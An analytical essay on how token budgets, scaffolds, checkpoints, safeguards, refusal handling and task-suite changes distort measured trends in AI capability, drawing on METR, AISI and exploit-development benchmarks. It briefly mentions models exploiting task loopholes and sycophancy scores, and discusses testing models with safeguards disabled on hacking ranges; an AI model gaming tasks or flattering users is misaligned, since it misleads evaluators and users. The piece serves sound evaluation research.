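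The fall from 8 months to 4.7 is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up during the winter of 2025–26. To test that, AISI would need to fit a trend to the same tasks from the same starting date, with and without the newest models. AISI did leave out one model at a time, which gave estimates of 4.1 to 5.0 months. This shows that no single model determined the February estimate, but it doesn't test the effect of the starting date, the task list or the token limit.

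Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, were well above both trends. The size of the gap is hard to establish because the suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

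With so few failures, the data barely constrain where the fitted success curve begins to fall, so the upper error bars are very wide. Six tasks are also too few to establish a lower bound. If they were a random sample of such tasks, a model that solved all six might, at 95% confidence, solve as few as 61% of tasks like them. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

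Later in 2026, AISI re-estimated the horizons at several token budgets. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a horizon that doubled every 8 months at the smaller budget would double every 5 months at the larger one. The horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

This supports the argument from the formula, but the 50-million-token figures are less certain. The longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. AISI could calculate that horizon only with a fitting method that penalizes extreme values, and the result depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

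### Ranges with budgets of 100 million tokens

AISI's cyber ranges need far more tokens than its narrow tasks. If AISI had applied its limit of 2.5 million tokens to the range "The Last Ones", every model's completion rate would have been zero through the spring of 2026. With 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint of the same model did so in 6 of 10.

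AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows the average number of steps completed by nine models, which did not all have the same token budget or number of runs. Three, including Mythos Preview, had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. Four had 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that, and the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stopped at 10 million. A comparison of all nine models therefore has to use the results at 10 million tokens. Charting each model's furthest progress would compare seven models with budgets of 100 million tokens against two with budgets of 10 million.

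The change in the number of runs can also distort a single model's curve. If 15 runs average 8 steps at 10 million tokens, and the 5 that continue happen to average 10, the curve jumps by 2 steps at that point even though the model has made no progress.

AISI's capture-the-flag results have a similar break. The chart for the two easier levels shows scores at 2.5 million tokens and goes back to November 2022, while the chart for the two harder levels shows scores at 50 million tokens and starts with models from August 2025. Mythos Preview's 73% on expert tasks is from the second chart, so it should not be added to a line of scores at 2.5 million tokens.

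In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a harder range than "The Last Ones", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, though AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

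These results show a large advance, but they are hard to place on a trend line because the scores jump from 0% to 100% and AISI could not say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as attackers with a foothold in the network. If all three models had the same advantage, they can still be compared with each other. Comparing them with a later model that starts outside the network would be unfair, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

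The two successful models differed in cost, but their success rates do not distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was about $168, and GPT-6 Astra's was $429. If AISI had stopped every run at $200, the difference would have appeared in the success rates. GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved the range in at least half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half, assuming that the limit did not change either model's approach.

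### Fixing tokens, fixing cost or publishing the whole curve

Other evaluators can easily reproduce a fixed token budget, and it stays the same when prices change, but a token from one model may cost far more than a token from another. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With the same number of tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra runs might close that gap, but only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

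A fixed dollar budget is closer to the limit an attacker faces, but prices change. If the price of a token halves every year, the same budget buys twice as many tokens each year, and an unchanged model with b = 5 gains 5 points a year. The attacker benefits from this gain even though the model has not improved. To track the models themselves, an evaluator could apply one year's prices throughout, but later models have no price for that year.

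Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $60 and three succeed, the cost per success is $20. The figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for one model, but it differs between models. A series that used each model's own best budget would therefore be a best-effort series.

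Evaluators who publish the whole curve of scores against tokens don't have to choose a single budget. Readers can take the score at any budget, multiply tokens by price to estimate the cost, and see whether the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped. Someone fitting a trend can do so at two budgets and report both slopes. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same budgets across a wide range, and AISI now tests leading models at several budgets.

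Cost is the main obstacle to testing with large token budgets. In AISI's experiment with 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost $4,800 per model. That is affordable, but the longest tasks need many more tokens. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to 1 billion tokens. An attempt of that size would cost about $850 at the price of AISI's Opus runs. AISI is looking for ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs, and for the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks.

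An evaluator cannot test a model at a larger budget after its developer has withdrawn it, so a series that includes withdrawn models must use the small budget of the original runs throughout. The evaluator can then start a second series at the larger budget, beginning with the oldest model still available. Comparing the two series over the models they share will show how much the budget changes the slope.

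## Scaffolds, elicitation effort and the version of the model tested

Two evaluators can give a model the same 50 million tokens and still get different scores, because the scaffold affects how the model uses them. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is software that determines, for example, what the model sees at each turn and what happens if it stops early.

### How much a scaffold can change a score

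Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. On another leaderboard, scores for one model differed by nearly 48 points.

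Some very large score gaps come from how evaluators connect a scaffold to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. It also cites another benchmark where scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models using the same scaffold. The choice of model mattered more there, but successive frontier models may score much closer together than the best and worst of those twelve.

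A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial coding tools with METR's usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and act again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each turn and carries out the one that the model rates highest. The analysis resampled the data many times and counted how often each scaffold gave the longer time horizon. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

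Commercial tools such as Codex and Claude Code are built mainly for people who check in on the work. METR's tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help. The token budget was probably not the problem, since quadrupling it for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the estimate.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical blog post, argues that much of the practical progress in this period came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses it. A commenter pointed out that METR had tested both tools. METR's result addresses the narrower claim that its scaffolds hold models back on its own tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the commercial tools help people who work with them.

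Scores also depend on the prompt and on the programming interface through which software sends requests to the model. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open-weight model on 198 science questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could have been chance. The interface can have a larger effect. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user.

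### A dip and a leap, or a leap and a plateau

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a test in which a model rewrites a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation, to make it run faster. The score is the best speedup the model achieves.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 252× | not given | 252× |
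| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 190× | 427× | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 399× | not given | 399× |

With the standard scaffold, the score falls by a quarter and then more than doubles. With the best reported score for each model, it rises by 69% and then falls by 6%. The choice of scores therefore changes when the large gain appears to happen.

The choice of scaffold also changes when the series crosses a threshold. Anthropic equates a 200× speedup with 8 hours of human work and a 300× speedup with 40 hours. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 falls short of the 8-hour threshold, and Mythos Preview is the first model to pass the 40-hour threshold. With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 had passed the 40-hour threshold two months earlier.

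Only the standard column compares all three models under the same conditions, so it is the better guide to how the models changed. The 427× figure is better evidence of what someone could do with Opus 4.6. The plateau in the last column has no value as evidence, because that column compares a model that used the experimental scaffold with one that didn't.

Opus 4.6 is the only possible bridge model between the two scaffolds. Its score was 2.25 times as high with the experimental scaffold. If the other models gained by the same factor, Opus 4.5 would reach 567× and Mythos Preview 898×, and the dip and the leap would both return. But if the experimental scaffold mainly compensated for a weakness of Opus 4.6, the other two might gain nothing. Running Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold would settle how much each gains.

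The dip may be partly due to chance. A best speedup is the maximum over several trials, so one lucky trial can raise it, and running more trials tends to raise it further. Opus 4.6 also did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on two of the other five tests in the same table, forecasting and writing a compiler, and better on the remaining three. These mixed results fit a modest overall change better than a large decline.

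### ExploitBench with and without nudges

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) varied one part of the scaffold. Their benchmark measures how far models get in exploiting 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, by checking for 16 capabilities in five tiers. Each model gets three runs of up to 300 turns on every vulnerability, and the headline result combines what the three runs achieved.

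In the baseline variant, every model works in the same simple scaffold without encouragement. In the nudged variant, the scaffold sends the model a reminder when it has gone 50 turns without submitting anything, has used three quarters of its turns, or stops early. For five of the nine models, the table shows the number of vulnerabilities on which each model reached the middle tier and the number on which it reached the highest capability.

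| Model | Middle tier, baseline | Middle tier, nudged | Highest capability, baseline | Highest capability, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro is three vulnerabilities ahead of GPT-5.5 in the baseline variant and 14 behind in the nudged one. Gemini fell partly because its programming interface failed about three times as often in the nudged runs, cutting them short. Mythos Preview has a large lead in both variants.

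Lee and Brumley use the baseline for their main results. Some models follow the reminders and others ignore them, so a score obtained with reminders partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest capability on 21 vulnerabilities across both variants combined. It did so on 18 in the baseline runs and 16 in the nudged runs, so 13 were reached in both, five only in the baseline runs and three only in the nudged runs. The combined figure comes from six runs, so it should not be put on the same line as results from three. Extra runs alone would probably have raised the total somewhat, because Mythos Preview typically succeeded in only two of the three runs on each of its 18 baseline successes.

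In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) show that a model's score can depend heavily on what the scaffold does when the model stops. They ran the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 of the ExploitBench vulnerabilities with a limit of 2,000 turns. The model demonstrated 32.4% of the capabilities when the run ended at its first stop. Two ways of continuing the run raised this to 53.3% and 67.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the same vulnerabilities, in nudged runs of 300 turns. MiMo is therefore far behind GPT-5.5 or ahead of it depending on the setup, and the conditions differed between the models in all of these comparisons.

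### Why a fixed scaffold may favour some generations

A scaffold's effect on scores depends on the model, so an evaluator who uses the same scaffold for every model can still mismeasure the rate of progress. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that no scaffold led consistently across seven models, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

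The average effect of a scaffold can be misleading. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on behaviour, not dangerous capabilities. With a scaffold that splits each question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. An analyst who used these two as bridge models would estimate an average gain of 1 point, which is wrong by almost 18 points for each model.

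The main concern for trends is that a scaffold's effect on scores may change with the model's ability. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores on software tasks. GPT-4o's ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 15.6 points. Scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of only 4.4 points even though it covers two models. The rise from GPT-4o to the newer models is 50 points when comparing the lowest scores and 39 when comparing the highest.

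The weakest models may also gain little from a complicated scaffold, because they cannot use it. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with a richer one across several DeepSeek models. The richer scaffold barely helped the early R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without.

A pattern like this can turn an acceleration into a slowdown. Suppose an evaluator tests three hypothetical models, released a year apart:

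| Model | Minimal scaffold | Gain from richer scaffold | Richer scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 12 | 32% |
| Third | 45% | 2 | 47% |

Progress speeds up from 10 to 25 points a year with the minimal scaffold but slows from 22 to 15 with the richer one. The evaluator kept the protocol fixed in both cases.

Strong models may or may not generally depend less on their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When it counted only tasks completed with full credit, the correlation between a model's average score and its variation across scaffolds was +0.16, too weak to mean much with ten models. On a more lenient measure, the correlation was −0.73, so the stronger models varied less.

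A simple scaffold can also lower the newest models' scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 does better on its cyber ranges when the scaffold summarizes earlier turns, a technique called compaction. A weak model that gets stuck early never needs compaction. If the fixed scaffold lacks it, models that can work for longer will score below their ability, and the series will understate progress.

### The dispute over fixed and best-effort series

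A fixed-protocol series puts models on equal terms and also limits tuning to the benchmark. Epoch AI warns that evaluators who customize the scaffold for each model may end up optimizing it for the benchmark being run, which would raise the score without making the model more capable at other tasks.

People who prefer best-effort series reply that a shared scaffold may suit one model and handicap another, so a low score may reflect only the handicap. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the evaluator's claim is about what a model can do.

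The stronger argument for a best-effort series is that attackers can choose their own scaffold. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It reached the highest capability on one vulnerability, which it had not done in either of the other variants, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51. Someone relying on the baseline results would have wrongly concluded that no public model could do this.

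Supporters of fixed protocols can answer that best-effort scores also measure the evaluator's effort. Suppose an evaluator tries several equally good setups, each giving a score with a standard error of 5 points, and reports the best. The reported score will be too high by an average of 2.8 points with two setups and 7.7 points with ten. If the newest model gets ten setups and its predecessor got two, the newest will appear about 5 points better on average even if the two models are equally capable. The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the setup on one set of runs and scoring it on another, as METR does with its development tasks. Scores will still rise, however, when extra effort finds a better setup.

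ExploitBench's main results use the same scaffold for every model, while ExploitGym, a separate benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities, pairs each model with its developer's recommended scaffold. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* gives ExploitGym's main result as 157 successes for Mythos Preview in Claude Code and 120 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Because the two models ran in different scaffolds, this result doesn't show how much of the 37-task difference comes from the models.

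As a compromise for controlled comparisons, OpenAI suggests that evaluators choose a fixed set of scaffolds in advance and run every model with all of them. Each scaffold then gives its own fixed-protocol series, and each model's highest score gives an approximate best-effort series. This takes more runs, but it shows whether the measured rate of progress depends on the scaffold. If progress speeds up under two quite different scaffolds, the conclusion that it has sped up is much safer than one based on a single scaffold. When deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, an evaluator should give more weight to the best-effort result, because crossing the threshold with any realistic setup is enough.

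The two kinds of series also need different rules for dating scores. In a fixed-protocol series, a score should carry the model's release date, even if the evaluator ran the test a year later. In a best-effort series, it should carry the first date when both the model and the scaffold were available. If someone builds a better scaffold in November for a model released in May, the new score shows what was possible in November, and plotting it in May would make progress up to May look faster than it was.

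### Checkpoints and their dates

Developers may keep improving a model after they announce it. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on two ranges. The earlier checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower". The newer one completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new model release.

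The result on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the later one would still lead by at least three successes about 18% of the time. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are further evidence of a real improvement.

A chart with one point per model name can show only one of these results, and the choice affects the slope. If an analyst plots 6 of 10 at the April announcement date, they credit the April checkpoint with an ability that AISI did not observe in it. If they plot only the first result, the later improvement will seem to come from the next model. Plotting both results, each at its own date, avoids the problem.

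"Its own date" can still mean several things. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24 and published the system card on April 7, 42 days later. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons grow by about 23% in 42 days. Using the internal date for one model and the public date for the others would create an error of that size. Internal dates are better for studying how fast a developer progresses, and public dates for studying what outsiders can use. Either way, the analyst should use the same kind of date throughout.

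### Safeguards and refusals

Developers add safeguards to stop people from using a model for harm. Some are trained into the model, and others are separate filters that block requests or answers. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards. A test without them estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. A test with them gives only a lower bound on what someone could do through the ordinary product, because attackers may find methods that the testers did not try.

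Scores for the same model with and without safeguards belong on separate lines of a chart. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card describes one new model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A chart of hacking scores could show a sharp drop from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, but a rise from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

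Safeguards can also differ by subject. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, requests to Claude Opus 5 that look like offensive hacking trigger a fallback instead of its normal response, but questions about biology do not. In Fable 5, biology questions also trigger a fallback. If an evaluator tests both models through the public product, the models' biology scores will reflect different safeguards, even if everything else matches.

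A model tested with "safeguards off" may still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues noted that Anthropic had described some test versions as "low-refusal" without saying how often they refused, and that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. They also found that outside evaluators mostly tested models through public interfaces with safeguards on. AISI has since run several tests with safeguards disabled. A series of scores that spans such a change could jump in the year evaluators gained better access.

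If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score is

reported score = (1 − r) · s

where r is the share of attempts the model refuses and s is its success rate on the rest. Suppose one model refuses 20% of attempts and succeeds on 70% of the others, for a score of 56%. Its successor refuses 40% and succeeds on 80% of the others, for a score of 48%. The successor did better whenever it tried, but the chart shows a decline.

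Leaving out the refused attempts gives scores of 70% and 80%. These are fair estimates of ability only if the refused tasks are as hard as the others, which is doubtful if the model refuses the most dangerous tasks and these are also the hardest. Without that assumption, the score a model would get if it never refused could lie anywhere between (1 − r) · s and (1 − r) · s + r, where r is the share of attempts refused and s is the score on the rest. The ranges for these two models are 56–76% and 48–88%, so we can't tell which is more capable without rerunning the tests after removing the models' tendency to refuse.

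The number of refusals counted depends on how they are detected. Gringras used a language model to judge whether responses were refusals, then checked how the results would have changed with a simple search for typical phrases. The phrase search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. Evaluators who change their method of detecting refusals therefore need to rescore the old transcripts.

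### Reasoning effort and faulty settings

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do before answering. A model may solve problems at high effort that it fails at low effort, so any series of scores should list the setting with the model's name. Anthropic treats configurations with and without written reasoning as separate models when it calculates its combined capability index. The setting names are less useful for comparing models from different developers, since "high" for one model may involve less reasoning than "high" for another.

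Evaluators also need to confirm that the reasoning effort setting took effect. When Epoch AI ran the open-weight model gpt-oss through one combination of services, the setting did not reach the model, which performed the same at low, medium and high. An evaluator who didn't check would have concluded that extra reasoning did not help the model.

Anthropic found a similar fault in its own tests. Its software limited all models to a context of 200,000 tokens, even those that could read 1 million. Anthropic re-ran Claude Opus 4.6 without this limit and used the updated scores in the Mythos Preview card. Keeping the old scores would have exaggerated the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

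Newer models may be especially prone to such faults. Epoch AI found that outside companies hosting open-weight models served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Some returned errors or cut answers short, which lowered the scores. These faults make the newest model's score too low at first. If the evaluator later fixes the software but doesn't rerun that model, the next model's improvement will look unusually large.

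### Labels and dates

Each of these conditions needs a label on the score, and some also need a date of their own.

| Condition | Label | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools, and whether anyone tuned it for this model | Release date of that version |
| Checkpoint | The developer's name for it, or "earlier" and "later" if it has none | When the developer finished it or made it available, by the same rule for every model |
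| Safeguards | On, reduced or off, and whether any refusals remained | When that configuration became available |
| Refusals | Share of attempts refused, how the evaluator detected them, and whether they count as failures | Date of any rescoring |
| Reasoning effort | Exact setting, and the service that ran the model | Date of the run |
| Corrected fault | Old score, new score and the reason | Date of the correction; the point stays at the model's date |

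Analysts should also record which edition of a system card they used, because developers edit cards after release. Six days after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the conditions of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". It also revised a benchmark score in the card for Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. The score revision hardly matters, but the change in token limit could move a result to a different series even though the score stayed the same.

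## Changes to the task suite and how to link old and new versions

When the tasks change, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones, even if the evaluator keeps the scaffold, budget and safeguards fixed. Evaluators repair or remove faulty tasks, add harder ones when the best models approach the maximum score, and sometimes move the whole suite to new software. In January 2026, METR did all three when it replaced its original suite, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1.

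Most of the tasks that METR removed or modified had confusing descriptions, loopholes that models could easily exploit, or scoring errors. METR also needed harder tasks. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took human contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Repairing broken tasks can widen the score gap between two models that have not changed. Suppose 10 tasks in a suite of 100 are impossible because their grading scripts reject correct answers. A weak model solves 27 of the other 90, and a strong one solves 81. If the evaluator repairs the scripts and both models do as well on those 10 tasks as on the rest, their scores rise from 27% to 30% and from 81% to 90%, so the gap grows from 54 points to 60. Closing a loophole that only the strong model exploited would shrink the gap instead.

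### Four ways to connect two versions

Designers of school and admissions tests have faced this problem for decades, because they need new questions every year. They call any method of relating scores on two tests linking. The strictest form, equating, makes the scores interchangeable. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, list five requirements for it. The two tests must measure the same ability, and they must be equally reliable. Converting a score to the other test and back must return the original score. Test-takers should have no reason to prefer one version. The conversion must also be the same whichever group of test-takers it is based on. New versions of AI suites rarely meet all five requirements, since evaluators usually want the new version to measure strong models more reliably than the old one.

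**Re-running the old models** on the new suite is the best method when they are still available and the evaluator can afford the runs.

**Scoring only the shared tasks** requires no new runs, but it works only for tasks that stayed the same. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and added 73, bringing the total to 228. Of the 155 tasks it kept, it changed the definition of 27, the human time estimate of 13, and both for another 13. That leaves 102 unchanged tasks. Old runs are also valid for the 13 tasks where only the time estimate changed, because the analyst can use the new time. The old results therefore cover 115 tasks, about half of the new suite.

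Test designers want the questions shared between versions to be a miniature of the whole test. METR's shared tasks would not be, because the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, and at most 14 of those can be shared. Comparing models on the shared tasks would give little information about the range in which the newest models differ.

**Using bridge models** works the same way as it does for a change of scaffold or budget. It also requires the same assumption, that the other models' scores would have shifted as the bridge models' scores did.

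**Fitting one statistical model to both versions** uses all of the results together. In item response theory, each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate). Suppose model A solves half of the old tasks and 27% of the new ones. Those rates correspond to log-odds of 0 and −1, so the new tasks are 1 unit harder. If model B has taken only the new tasks and solves half of them, its ability is 1 unit above A's, and it should solve about 73% of the old tasks.

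Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model of this kind to the 228 tasks of METR's newer suite. They let a task's difficulty depend on how long humans need to complete it, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a random term specific to the task. Such a fit determines difficulties only relative to one another. If two suites shared no tasks and no AI models, the analyst could raise the estimated difficulty of every task in one suite by the same amount, raise the estimated abilities of the AI models tested on it to match, and fit the data equally well.

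Human time offers another way to link the suites because it is a unit independent of both. An hour-long task in the old suite might be about as hard for AI as one in the new suite. If the match were exact, time horizons from the two suites would already be on the same scale. But Nguyen and Fithian formally define a horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, so changing the tasks also changes what the horizon measures.

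### METR's horizons before and after the change

METR re-estimated 14 models and published the old and new 50% horizons side by side for seven of them.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
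| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The larger suite also reduced uncertainty at the top, lowering the upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, compared with 6 of 14 in the old suite, so most of the added precision depends on estimated task lengths.

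The table shows the risk of relying on a single bridge model. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes on the old suite, and METR's announcement gives no new figure for it. Using the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the bridge gives a linking factor of 0.42 and an estimated horizon of 48 minutes on the new suite, while using GPT-5 gives a factor of 1.55 and an estimate of 177 minutes. These estimates differ by nearly two doublings, or about eight months of progress at the newer suite's rate.

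Using several bridge models lets the analyst check whether one factor fits all of them. Here it does not, because the weakest models went down and the others went up. A better conversion has two parameters:

log(new horizon) = A + B · log(old horizon)

If B is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor. If B is above 1, the new suite spreads the models further apart. One common method sets B to the standard deviation of the new log horizons divided by that of the old ones, then chooses A so that the averages match. Unlike an ordinary regression, this method gives the same relation in both directions, as equating requires. For the seven models in the table, B is 1.27, and Opus 4.1 gets a horizon of 137 minutes.

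Multiplying the logarithms of the horizons by B divides the doubling time by B, whereas multiplying every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. For models released since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days. Dividing that by 1.27 gives 130 days, very close to the 131 days METR calculated from the new suite.

This steepening depends mostly on GPT-4. Without its two versions, B is only 1.06, which would reduce the doubling time from 165 days to 156. GPT-4's horizons are also especially uncertain, because all four of its figures in the table lie between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. A small change in GPT-4's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot. The shorter doubling time is weak evidence that the old suite had understated recent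 progress.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. It described progress as 20% faster under the new suite. The doubling time is 21% shorter, so the number of doublings per year is 26% higher.

The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only partly reassuring. METR points out that the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite keeps most of the old tasks. Two estimates that share so much data should differ by less than the interval allows.

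### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran the old suite in Vivaria, which it built itself, and then moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To measure the effect of this change, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
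|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not given | not given |

The software made almost no difference on the new tasks, but on the old ones the horizon fell by 35% for GPT-4o and rose by 34% for Sonnet 4.5. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, and concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Only 3 individual tasks showed a significant difference between the systems, fewer than the eight or nine that chance alone could produce in 170 tests at the 5% level.

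The results for o3 show why it is hard to separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of the new software. Changing the tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Either the effect of the new tasks depends on the software, or random variation between runs accounts for the difference. METR attributes most of the changes in its horizon estimates to the new tasks and random variation, and relatively little to the software.

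METR ran a few models on both the old and new tasks, in both Vivaria and Inspect, so it could check whether the change of software affected scores. If it had run only the old tasks in Vivaria and the new tasks in Inspect, nobody could have separated the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks. Evaluators who plan to change both their tasks and their software can use the same design.

### Why the long-run trend stayed the same

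METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new suite has no horizons for models from before 2023. To estimate the long-run trend, METR combined the old horizons of these three models with the new horizons of the later ones. The combined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before, although a straight line fits it slightly less well.

The same revisions shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. The GPT-4 versions come at the start of the post-2023 series, so lowering their points makes the line much steeper. They are near the middle of the series that starts in 2019, so they hardly affect its slope.

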